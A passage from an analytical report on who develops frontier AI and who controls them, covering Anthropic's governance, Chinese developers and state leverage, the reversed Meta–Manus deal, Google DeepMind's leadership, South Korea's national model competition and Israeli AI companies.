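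The co-founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Issuing new stock can't dilute it. The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so they can keep it even if they give away 98% of their shares. At Meta and Alphabet, by contrast, a founder's extra votes generally disappear when the founder sells the shares that carry them. If most of Anthropic's founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share ceases to exist once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

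If the trust lost confidence in the chief executive, Dario Amodei, it could elect directors willing to dismiss him, and the founders' 50.1% would not count in the election for those seats. The founders could block a merger or anything else that needs a general shareholder vote. Public shareholders ordinarily can't decide any of these questions.

A single vacancy can take away the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board shortly before the filing. The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive holding the casting vote in a tie.

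The founders may also be able to defeat the trust outright. The trust's governing agreement was not public when loops wrote, but loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If this is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while many employees support it or stay neutral. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and employees who own stock in a fast-growing company have a financial reason to do the same. The trust would be much stronger if enough founders left, because their share would disappear, while the trust's share has no end date.

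### Is the frontier a contest among three companies?

Gul's Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Segal names the same three as the largest engines of AI innovation. Both are informed opinions rather than measurements. Gul is also inconsistent about the number of leading developers. He lists xAI as one of three model-first frontier laboratories but leaves it out of the contest, and later writes that the United States fields "one or two champions".

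The model counts partly support the claim. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have 41 credits for notable models in 2025. The United States total is 59, so their share is about 70% if none of their models were joint projects. But there is no clear gap after third place, because Anthropic had only two more than xAI.

Gul's meaning is closer to how the companies' models compare in use than to how many they release. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic fell behind in practical model quality in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests that the lead can change within months. Microsoft and Amazon have enormous computing resources, but it is reasonable to leave them out because Epoch AI has a low opinion of their laboratories.

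Whether Meta and xAI belong on the list depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the models that people currently find most capable, Gul's list of three is probably right. If it means the models trained with the most compute, as in Epoch AI's definition, a company with very large data centres can qualify without having the best model, and the list could well be longer. Gul's three are not fully separate competitors, since Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and rents it many of the computers that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

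## Which Chinese organisations develop frontier AI, and how are they tied to the state?

China has more organisations training strong models than the United States, and they span a wider range of industries. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery service and a maker of phones and household goods. Most are private. The government owns shares in some, buys from others and can stop their staff from travelling, but there is little public evidence that it decides which models they build.

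"Frontier" here means close to the most capable models in use, since few Chinese models have met Epoch AI's definition by training compute. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a consensus in Silicon Valley that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a similar gap for cybersecurity skills. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

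The releases in the table are examples with known dates, and several developers have probably issued newer versions.

| Developer | Origin | Main models | Example release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max, updated September 2026 |
| Baidu | Web search | ERNIE | ERNIE 4.5, June 2025 |
| ByteDance | Social media, including TikTok | Doubao; Seedance for video | Seedance 2.0, February 2026 |
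| Tencent | Messaging and games | Hunyuan | Hunyuan-A13B, June 2025 |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones and chips | Pangu | Open-weight Pangu models, June 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | V and R series | V4, April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up, 2023 | Kimi | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Tsinghua University, 2019 | GLM | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Start-up, 2021 | M series; Hailuo for video | M2, October 2025 |
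| StepFun | Start-up, 2023 | Step | Step-3, July 2025 |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances and cars | MiMo | First MiMo model, April 2025 |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat | LongCat 2.0, June 2026 |
| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory, 2018 | Wu Dao, Emu | Emu3.5, October 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory, 2020 | Intern | Intern-S1, July 2025 |

### Baidu and the other internet companies

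Baidu was the early leader. It had run a large AI laboratory for years, and in March 2023 it became the first big Chinese technology company to present a rival to ChatGPT. It kept its best models closed, and its chief executive, Robin Li, publicly argued that closed models were better. But in June 2025 it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the change to competition from capable open models with permissive licences.

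Baidu did not regain its lead by opening its models, and it had far fewer notable models than Alibaba in 2025. In early 2026, the stock market briefly valued MiniMax, a company about five years old, above Baidu, according to Fortune (2026). Baidu's value also depends on its search advertising, so the comparison reflects more than the two companies' models.

Alibaba is now the most prominent of the internet companies developing AI, at least outside China, where many developers build on its Qwen models. ByteDance is better known abroad for video. In early 2026, a realistic clip of two film stars fighting, made with its Seedance model, alarmed Hollywood, and ByteDance paused the model's worldwide launch after studios threatened to sue. As in the United States, some of the largest developers own parts of their competitors. Tencent, which trains its own models, has invested in DeepSeek, and Alibaba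 has invested in Moonshot.

### Huawei as a chip supplier

Huawei trains models too, but its Ascend chips matter more to the rest of the field. American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell to China, and Huawei is the main domestic alternative, though it can't yet replace much of that supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

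According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In his view, Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage from CUDA, the software most AI developers write for, and the remaining constraint is how many chips Chinese factories can make.

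Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* looked at hiring by DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, and concluded that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic chips. Job advertisements are indirect evidence, since they describe the skills a company wants, not the chips it used to train its last model. Meituan has gone further than most, training LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. This shows that a developer can train a large model without Nvidia, but not how much more it costs to do so.

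### How the leading names changed

In 2023 and 2024, investors favoured six start-ups: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. The press called them the "six tigers" or "six little dragons". In January 2025, Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* described them as outpacing the rest of the field.

That same month DeepSeek, which was not one of the six, released its R1 reasoning model and almost immediately became the best-known Chinese developer. Liang had set it up in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used computers to choose its trades. Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles* compares its technical success with the difficulties of the six. Baichuan has since concentrated on medicine, and 01.AI stopped training very large models.

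The leading developer has kept changing. Z.ai drew most of the attention in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, which was especially good at coding. At its peak, the company's market value was about $128 billion, or roughly 1,200 times its revenue in the previous year. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai's shares fell 40% in two days, according to Fortune (2026). In blind comparisons, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every rival for building web pages. By October, Z.ai was ahead again on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

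Xiaomi and Meituan joined later, and both quickly found users outside China. Gul dates Meituan's entry to LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, but the company had released its first large LongCat model in September 2025. A list of leading Chinese developers can therefore go out of date within a few months or omit a company because few people abroad have noticed its earlier models.

### State-backed laboratories

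The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute that the science ministry and Beijing's city government helped set up in 2018. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, led the project. BAAI has been less prominent since, but people who worked on its early models went on to build commercial ones.

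Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, still trains large models, particularly for scientific work. The state also funds Tsinghua and other public universities. But companies produce most of the notable models, so the state's influence on frontier AI depends largely on its influence over those companies.

### State investment funds

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. The Information reported the terms from two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. All but one of the investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes in DeepSeek and can't sell for five years. The exception is the National Artificial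 Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested directly, has voting rights and can sell at any time.

The fund contributed only 1 billion yuan, according to TrendForce (2026). That is about 2% of the money raised and would buy roughly 0.3% of the company at the reported valuation. The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan and names Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest outside backers.

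In May, before the round closed, Fortune (2026) described DeepSeek's first outside investment as a cheque from the Chinese government and named a different state fund, which finances chipmakers, as the lead investor. The final terms gave the state a much smaller stake than that suggested, and a fund with 0.3% cannot outvote Liang. Its special terms do suggest that he thought it wise to treat it better than the other investors, although nobody has reported what it asked for.

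### Government customers

Z.ai probably depends more on sales to the state than any other leading start-up. Installing models on customers' own computers brings in 85% of its revenue, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East* describes the typical customer as a bank, a telecoms operator, a state-owned company or a government agency that wants to keep its data in-house. Z.ai's engineers install the model, adapt it to the customer's work and hand it over.

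These figures do not separate public customers from private ones, so the state's share of Z.ai's revenue could be well below 85%. The newsletter AI Proem's *How to understand China's LLMs as a business* nevertheless calls government deals the core of Z.ai's approach and links them to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Domestic demand grew after DeepSeek released R1 and many city governments became interested in using AI. The Information reported that Z.ai's revenue had risen as much as fourfold in the first half of that year, partly for this reason.

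It is reasonable to infer that a customer this important can ask a supplier for particular features or expect other cooperation, but the sales figures alone cannot confirm it. The inference also applies poorly to MiniMax, which gets 71% of its revenue from consumer apps. One of them, Talkie, has been among the most downloaded entertainment apps in the United States.

### Party organisations inside companies

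Chinese law requires companies to provide what Communist Party organisations need for their activities. The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any workplace with at least three full members, so a large technology company almost always has one. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have had Party committees for years.

A Party committee's role depends on who owns the company. Under the Party constitution, a committee in a state-owned company is supposed to discuss and decide major matters. In a private company, it is supposed to ensure that the company follows the law and Party policy, but has no formal power to choose products or directors. It may still have informal influence, especially if senior managers belong to it, but there is hardly any public evidence that a Party committee has changed what a private developer trained or released.

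In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. That right does not extend to the board of ByteDance's parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.

### Limits on travel, investment and foreign sales

The government controls AI staff more directly. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The controls began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, and some senior researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers.

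By September officials had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which summarises further reporting by Bloomberg, adds that the requirement was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether the same rules applied to every family. Accounts of how officials apply the controls come from anonymous sources, but part of the legal basis is public. Under rules in force since 15 September, the authorities can stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that might endanger China's industrial or technological security.

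Regulators have also told Moonshot and StepFun to refuse American investment unless the government approves it, and have decided on similar limits for ByteDance, according to Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This account also relies on anonymous sources. If it is accurate, officials can influence who owns a private developer without buying a stake.

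Restrictions on foreign sales are newer. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the controls would cover models running on computers abroad but not access through an API.

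Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. As ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The registration gave officials more oversight of a practice they had so far allowed.

### Stock-market listings

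Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, and Moonshot has considered doing the same. Mainland companies must file with China's securities regulator before listing there or abroad, so the state can delay or prevent a listing. A delay could seriously harm a company that needs the money to train its next model.

After a share sale, a company also has to satisfy investors. It publishes accounts, and investors can sell their shares if they lose confidence, as they did with Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in July. Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan, but it lost 4.7 billion yuan, about 6.5 times its revenue. These losses make it dependent on private investors, even if many of its customers are in the public sector.

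### How independent are the companies?

Chinese developers follow different business strategies, which suggests that the government doesn't set them. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, while DeepSeek gives its best models away. Alibaba offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then resumed releasing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the Qwen 3.6 model for commercial reasons, because it owns a large cloud business and can serve many users itself.

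Chinese media described a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted more income from the API. Cheung and Wang think the dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's technology chief, Zhou Jingren. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* similarly reports that Lin Junyang, the former head of Qwen, left after disagreeing with the chief executive over commercial priorities. Neither account describes any government involvement.

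Liang told investors before DeepSeek's funding round that he put basic research ahead of short-term profit and intended to keep making open models. His control of the company lets him do this even if other shareholders object. In a sign of friction with officials, China's internet regulator was investigating in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), citing Gizmodo.

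The companies appear to make most of their own product decisions, but they do so knowing that officials can withhold a passport, an investment or permission to export. Webster has no doubt that the government could also stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means.

### Why so many Chinese developers release their weights

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares Chinese developers with the American internet companies that once offered free email and social networks in return for users' data and attention. The comparison is limited because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends the developer no data and sees no advertisements, so the developer has to benefit in another way.

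One benefit of opening a model is publicity. Zhipu's main model was closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that a company could become famous by opening its model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. He also thought Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not trust a Chinese company's API. With open weights, they can keep their data on their own machines.

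Open weights also help a developer that is short of chips. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large hosting companies such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 once Moonshot released it. The host supplies the computers, so Moonshot reaches users it could not serve itself. But the host may keep the customer's money, so Moonshot and later Alibaba have asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

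The financial effect of giving away model weights is hard to judge. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI, but weaker models, lower prices and Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for software could all contribute to that gap.

Cheung and Wang emphasise the government's strategic reasons. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a leading model once its weights are public. Banks, government offices and the armed forces can run the model on their own machines, where no supplier can cut them off. The government may also gain influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

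These reasons better explain why the government permits open releases than why companies choose them. The timing also favours a commercial explanation. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a national plan from 2017, but Zhipu and Baidu kept their main models closed for years afterwards. They changed course only after DeepSeek had shown what a company could gain from open releases. Official approval probably made that choice safer, but it is conditional. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability".

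### Manus and the disputed nationality of a company

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the company behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, moved to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Butterfly Effect adapted models more than it developed them. The dispute over the company's nationality still matters to developers because any of them could try a similar move.

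Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Manus was then legally based in Singapore and had an American owner, but the Chinese government looked at where the founders came from and where they had built the technology.

On 8 January China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus. In March officials called two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country (Quartz, 2026). Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to reverse the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

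China's order prohibits the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project" (quoted in Gordon 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). The Chinese authorities may have called Manus a project so that they could claim its technology and team without having to argue that a company registered in Singapore was legally Chinese. The founders' presence in China probably gave the order more force than its wording did, because Meta owned the company but the people it most wanted could not leave the country.

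Meta complied, and from the beginning of June it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus told some users to back up their work, because it was going to delete data they had created since the sale. By early September it was operating independently again under its founders. Meta had completed the purchase before having to undo it, although TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) calls it "proposed".

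It is still unclear who will own Manus. Its earlier investors included Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder. If that happens, a dataset that classifies companies by head office would still list Manus under Singapore, while one that classifies them by ownership might move it from the United States to China, even if its staff and their work stayed the same.

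## What do the United Kingdom, South Korea, Israel and other countries contribute?

South Korea had eight notable models in 2025, and no other country outside the United States and China had more than one in the corrected count. The United Kingdom and Israel contribute more to frontier AI than this count reflects, mostly through people who work for American companies. The South Korean government supports domestic developers. France and Canada each have one well-known company that trains general-purpose models.

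### From DeepMind to Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One of its early programs learned to play Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, before it had a product to sell.

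For the next nine years DeepMind was unusually independent for a subsidiary, keeping its name, chief executive and London headquarters. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a match in Seoul. Its AlphaFold system later predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to earn Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. The founders tried for years to negotiate a legal structure that would give Google less control, but the talks ended in 2021 without a deal.

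Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, whose main site was in California. Its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google found it harder to justify dividing its people and computers between two laboratories. In April 2023 it merged them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge, and assigned the new laboratory to build Gemini.

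Google DeepMind's leadership changed again on 5 August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory day to day and oversees Gemini. He is a senior vice-president, not chief executive, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The change came after delays to a Gemini model and the loss of several senior researchers, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and left for Anthropic.

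### In what sense is Google DeepMind British?

The laboratory has its headquarters and one of its largest research sites in London, but the merger brought in many staff in California. The laboratory also has teams in countries such as France, Switzerland and Canada.

Alphabet, an American company, owns Google DeepMind. Unlike in some defence companies, the British government has no special share that would let it block a decision.

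Decision-making has moved towards California. Hassabis also answered to Pichai, but he probably had more freedom to disagree because he had founded the laboratory and held the title of chief executive. As chairman, he can still influence the laboratory's strategy, but he no longer manages the work on Gemini.

Google's researchers in London probably train their models mostly on computers in the United States. Google opened a data centre in Hertfordshire, north of London, in 2025, but most of its large sites are American.

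Google DeepMind is best described as an American developer that began in Britain and still does much of its research there. Britain gains well-paid research jobs and a supply of experienced people, some of whom start their own companies. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London.

Most other British developers train specialised models. Stability AI became known for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator it released in 2022. Wayve trains models that drive cars, and Synthesia's models produce videos with artificial presenters. Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company, uses AI to design drugs.

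### South Korea's main developers

LG AI Research is the laboratory of the LG group, which makes household appliances, batteries and chemicals. Its EXAONE models accounted for half of South Korea's notable models in 2025. Bae Kyung-hoon led the laboratory until he became science minister that year, and he now oversees a government competition in which it is competing.

Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and was early to train large Korean-language models, starting with HyperCLOVA in 2021. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need. Former Naver researchers founded Upstage, a much smaller company, in 2020. Its first Solar models were small enough to run on a single chip.

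These companies have begun to train bigger models. Ahn and Seo (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from its predecessor's 519 billion. Lim Woo-hyung, the co-head of LG AI Research, told them that small models alone could not close the gap with the largest foreign companies.

### The competition to build a national model

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build foundation models, large general-purpose models that other organisations can adapt. LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, which grew out of a games company, each led a team. The ministry supports the teams mainly with computing power, compares their models about every six months and eliminates teams until two remain.

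A team has to train its own model and may not simply adapt a foreign one. The ministry applied this rule strictly in the first round, in January 2026, when it excluded Naver Cloud, one of the country's most experienced developers, for using a ready-made component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Naver argued that such components were standard and that it had built the core of the model itself. NC AI was also eliminated in that round, because of its score.

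The ministry had meant to eliminate only one team, so it held an extra selection and added a start-up called Motif Technologies. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Motif lost its place in the second round, on 18 August 2026. The ministry at first announced only which teams had survived. Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* that Motif asked the ministry to publish all the scores and the other teams agreed.

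| Team leader | Model | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark results. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. The ministry called Motif 3 the best-performing model from outside the United States and China. But Motif did worst with experts and users. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister responsible, said it was weaker in usability and practical application.

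Ryu also said that no single category was decisive, but the scores suggest that the user category mattered most. Without it, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points out of 75, and LG last with 50.1. AI professionals awarded 15 of the 25 user points, and a panel of 185 members of the public awarded the other ten. Ryu said the public's points did not change the outcome (Ahn, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

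There was also a dispute about "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, to investigate. It found no proof that any team's model had systematically memorised the tests, so the ministry did not consider the accusation in its scoring.

Academics have criticised the judging. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (Seo, 2026) cites Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who would give a foreign index no more than 20–30% of the weight, because otherwise South Korea would be spending public money to climb a foreign leaderboard. The index carried 25 of the 100 points, which was already within that range. Lee also wants the ministry to judge usability by figures that others can reproduce, such as response time and running cost, rather than by impressions. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants the ministry to set specific targets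 in advance, so that teams know what to prepare for and can accept the result.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the competition. Each was due to have about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from 768. Renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) a team, according to Ahn. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *독파모 끝까지 간다* that the ministry plans to choose the final two in February 2027 and then continue its support through a fourth phase.

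The competition has produced several respectable models in little more than a year, and Epoch AI lists models from all four second-round teams as notable. However, Bae admits that many South Korean workplaces use Chinese open-weight models, and he wants the next models to be ones people choose to use, as Seo (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다"*. The government could help by buying domestic models. South Korea has budgeted 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027, and companies and academics are asking the government to create early demand for these models as well as pay for their development, according to Kim (2026) in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*.

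### A larger bet on one frontier model

Ryu doubts that the competition can produce a frontier model. He told reporters in October 2026 that a thousand chips per company were too few, and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources (Ahn 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

The government has therefore planned a separate project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The hardware budget is about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and other costs.

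This is a large sum by the standards of other governments. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts across Europe from 2013 to 2024, of which the United Kingdom accounted for $1.6 billion. The figures aren't directly comparable, because most governments buy AI for their own use, while South Korea would be investing in a developer.

The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the competition's two winners. Bae told parliament that he had changed the plan because giving more than 10,000 chips to chosen companies might look like favouritism. Any company will now be able to apply, and the state will invest in return for a share of ownership instead of giving a grant. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, Seo (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*. Park still feared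 that the project would create a privileged monopoly and that companies would feel pressure to contribute.

South Korean officials planned to choose the recipient of the government's frontier AI funding around February 2027, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모*. As of October, they had not decided whether to create a new company or allow foreign investors. Both decisions will affect how much control the government gets for its money.

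Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes instead for a model close to the best Chinese ones. The total that Park gave, about $12 billion, is a tenth of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 funding round but more than the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek reportedly raised in June. The goal is plausible on cost if private investors contribute that much, but the project would still lack DeepSeek's experience.

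### Israel's developers and foreign employers

AI21 Labs was the Israeli company most like OpenAI. Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded it in 2017. Its Jurassic-1 model, released in 2021, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. Its later Jamba models used a design that processes long texts more efficiently than a standard transformer.

The company then fell behind. Orbach (2026) reports in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* that it cut its staff from 180 to 70 in May 2026 and that Shashua then left. AI21 had changed its business focus four times by November, when Shoham and Goshen discussed their mistakes and a new product in an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

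Safe Superintelligence is harder to assess. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company announced at the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing before that. Its Tel Aviv office could therefore do important research for years without releasing a model that outsiders could count.

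Many more Israelis work for established foreign companies. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Intel have research or engineering centres in the country. Nvidia greatly expanded its Israeli operations in 2020 by buying Mellanox, which makes networking equipment that lets thousands of chips train one model together. Amazon bought Annapurna Labs in 2015, and its engineers in Israel and the United States now design Amazon's AI chips, which Anthropic uses for Claude. Israeli engineers have helped develop equipment used for many frontier models, though counts of models by country don't include this work.

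Liu and Turobov found that national AI policies often focus on visible results, such as language models and large investments, and overlook the design work and networking hardware that make them possible.

### Recent purchases of Israeli companies

Foreign companies bought at least three Israeli AI businesses in the autumn of 2026. Decart, which trains models that generate video in real time, was by far the largest. It was worth about $4 billion in May, and Anthropic later discussed buying it for $6 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion*. Anthropic cancelled the purchase after examining the company's affairs, The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart* reported. Amazon then bought Decart, reportedly for more than $7.5 billion, and confirmed the deal on 23 November, according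 to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026).

The other two companies, Inferize and NeuReality, supply infrastructure. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, paid $100–130 million for Inferize, a ten-month-old start-up that shortens the time needed to launch large models, according to Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026). The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026) reports that Unconventional AI, an American chip start-up, bought NeuReality, another chip start-up.

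Of the three, only Decart was a developer as this report uses the term. Any models it trains from now on may count as Amazon's, even if the same people in Israel build them.

### Why Israel has few notable models

Money is probably the main reason Israeli AI developers sell to American companies. AI21 raised $636 million between 2017 and mid-2026, about half a per cent of what OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round. Few Israeli investors could finance a company that needs billions of dollars before it makes a profit, so promising developers have to look for money abroad. An American buyer can often offer both cash and computers.

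Israel's home market is small, so its start-ups usually plan to sell in the United States from the beginning. This makes a specialised product, or a sale to an American company, more attractive than a general-purpose Hebrew model. South Korean developers, by contrast, can sell Korean-language models to large domestic industrial groups.

AI developers in the Middle East and North Africa have less public computing power to draw on than those in some other regions. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, found three state-backed AI supercomputers there by 2025, compared with 27 in East Asia and the Pacific outside China. These regional figures do not show what Israel itself spends.

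Part of the gap also comes from how models are counted, because work by Israelis at Google or Nvidia usually counts as American. Counting it as Israeli would credit the country with more models without giving it more control over them.

### France, Canada and some smaller contributors

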